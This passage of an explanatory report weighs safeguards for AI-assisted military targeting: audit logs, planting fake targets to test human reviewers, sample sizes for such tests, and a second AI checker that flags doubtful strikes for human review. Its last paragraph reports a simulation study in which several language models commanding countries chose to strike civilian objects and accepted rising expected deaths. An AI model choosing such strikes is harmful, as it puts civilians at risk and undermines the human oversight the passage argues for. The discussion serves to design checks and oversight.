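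A blockchain can show that nobody changed an entry, but not that the entry was honest. If auditors criticised headquarters with low rejection rates, staff could reject a few valid targets each day to look thorough. The figures are more useful if an auditor can also have a separate team investigate a random sample of approved targets, much as laboratories recheck a tenth of the slides they judged normal.

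### Planting false targets

In addition to logging what reviewers do, planting mistakes in the cases they review can show what they would miss. For decades, airports have used software that inserts pictures of guns or bombs into X-ray images of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught the fake. Staff who read Pap smears in American laboratories must also pass a yearly test on slides with known answers.

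No government or legal body seems to have proposed planting fake targets to test reviewers. An airport screener who misses a fake image lets through a bag that would have gone onto the plane anyway, but if a reviewer approves a fake target, a missile could hit whatever stands at its coordinates. The safest way would be to run tests on a copy of the system with no link to weapons, but reviewers would then know they were being tested and would probably be more careful than usual. Fakes in a live queue would need coordinates that every weapon system refuses, such as a point on a test range, and a final check that removes them.

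Small tests are also imprecise. A headquarters that catches 27 of 30 planted mistakes has a measured catch rate of 90 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be between about 74 and 97 per cent. Measuring the rate to within five points would take roughly 140 planted mistakes. That is manageable over a month for a whole headquarters, but too many for judging one officer, who might see only a few in a week.

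Whoever invents the fakes will also tend to think of errors the organisation already knows. Before February 2026, a tester at Centcom might have planted a tank that was really a lorry. Planting a barracks that had become a school ten years earlier would have taken more imagination, though the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade had given the Pentagon at least one example to work from.

### A second AI checker

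The proposal closest to adoption is to have software look for reasons not to strike. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated check against public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. NDTV reports that, under the April doctrine, AI is likewise expected to check whether data from several sources agree. Palantir's new review tools in Maven are the only safeguard on this list known to have been introduced since Minab.

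A checker is attractive because it can check every target and direct people to a few. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the checker catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It flags 8 wrong targets and about 50 good ones. People could spend 15 minutes on each of these roughly 58 targets in under 15 hours, compared with 250 hours for all 1,000. These rates are invented, and Palantir has not published real ones.

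The checker fails if it uses the same information as the system it checks. A program that compared the Minab target with the Defense Intelligence Agency's database would have found perfect agreement. The checker needs a source that the original process didn't use, such as business listings or recent commercial images. These sources reveal little about whether a man is a fighter, so a checker would have helped far more at Minab than with Lavender's list.

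People may also relax if they think software is checking for them, as some Centcom staff reportedly did with Maven. If reviewers only glance at the 942 unflagged targets because the software has cleared them, they are unlikely to catch the two wrong ones. The checker is safest if it can only hold targets back for a person to review, and its clearance never counts as approval.

A language model in this role would weigh civilian harm in its own way, and models differ widely. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) put GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 in charge of countries in 90 simulated crises and let them choose targets. All three attacked civilian objects. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90, and the models accepted more expected deaths as the crises went on. These were general models that have since been overtaken,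 and choosing targets in a game differs from checking a file for errors. But Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. Whoever buys a checker would be making that choice for every target it clears.
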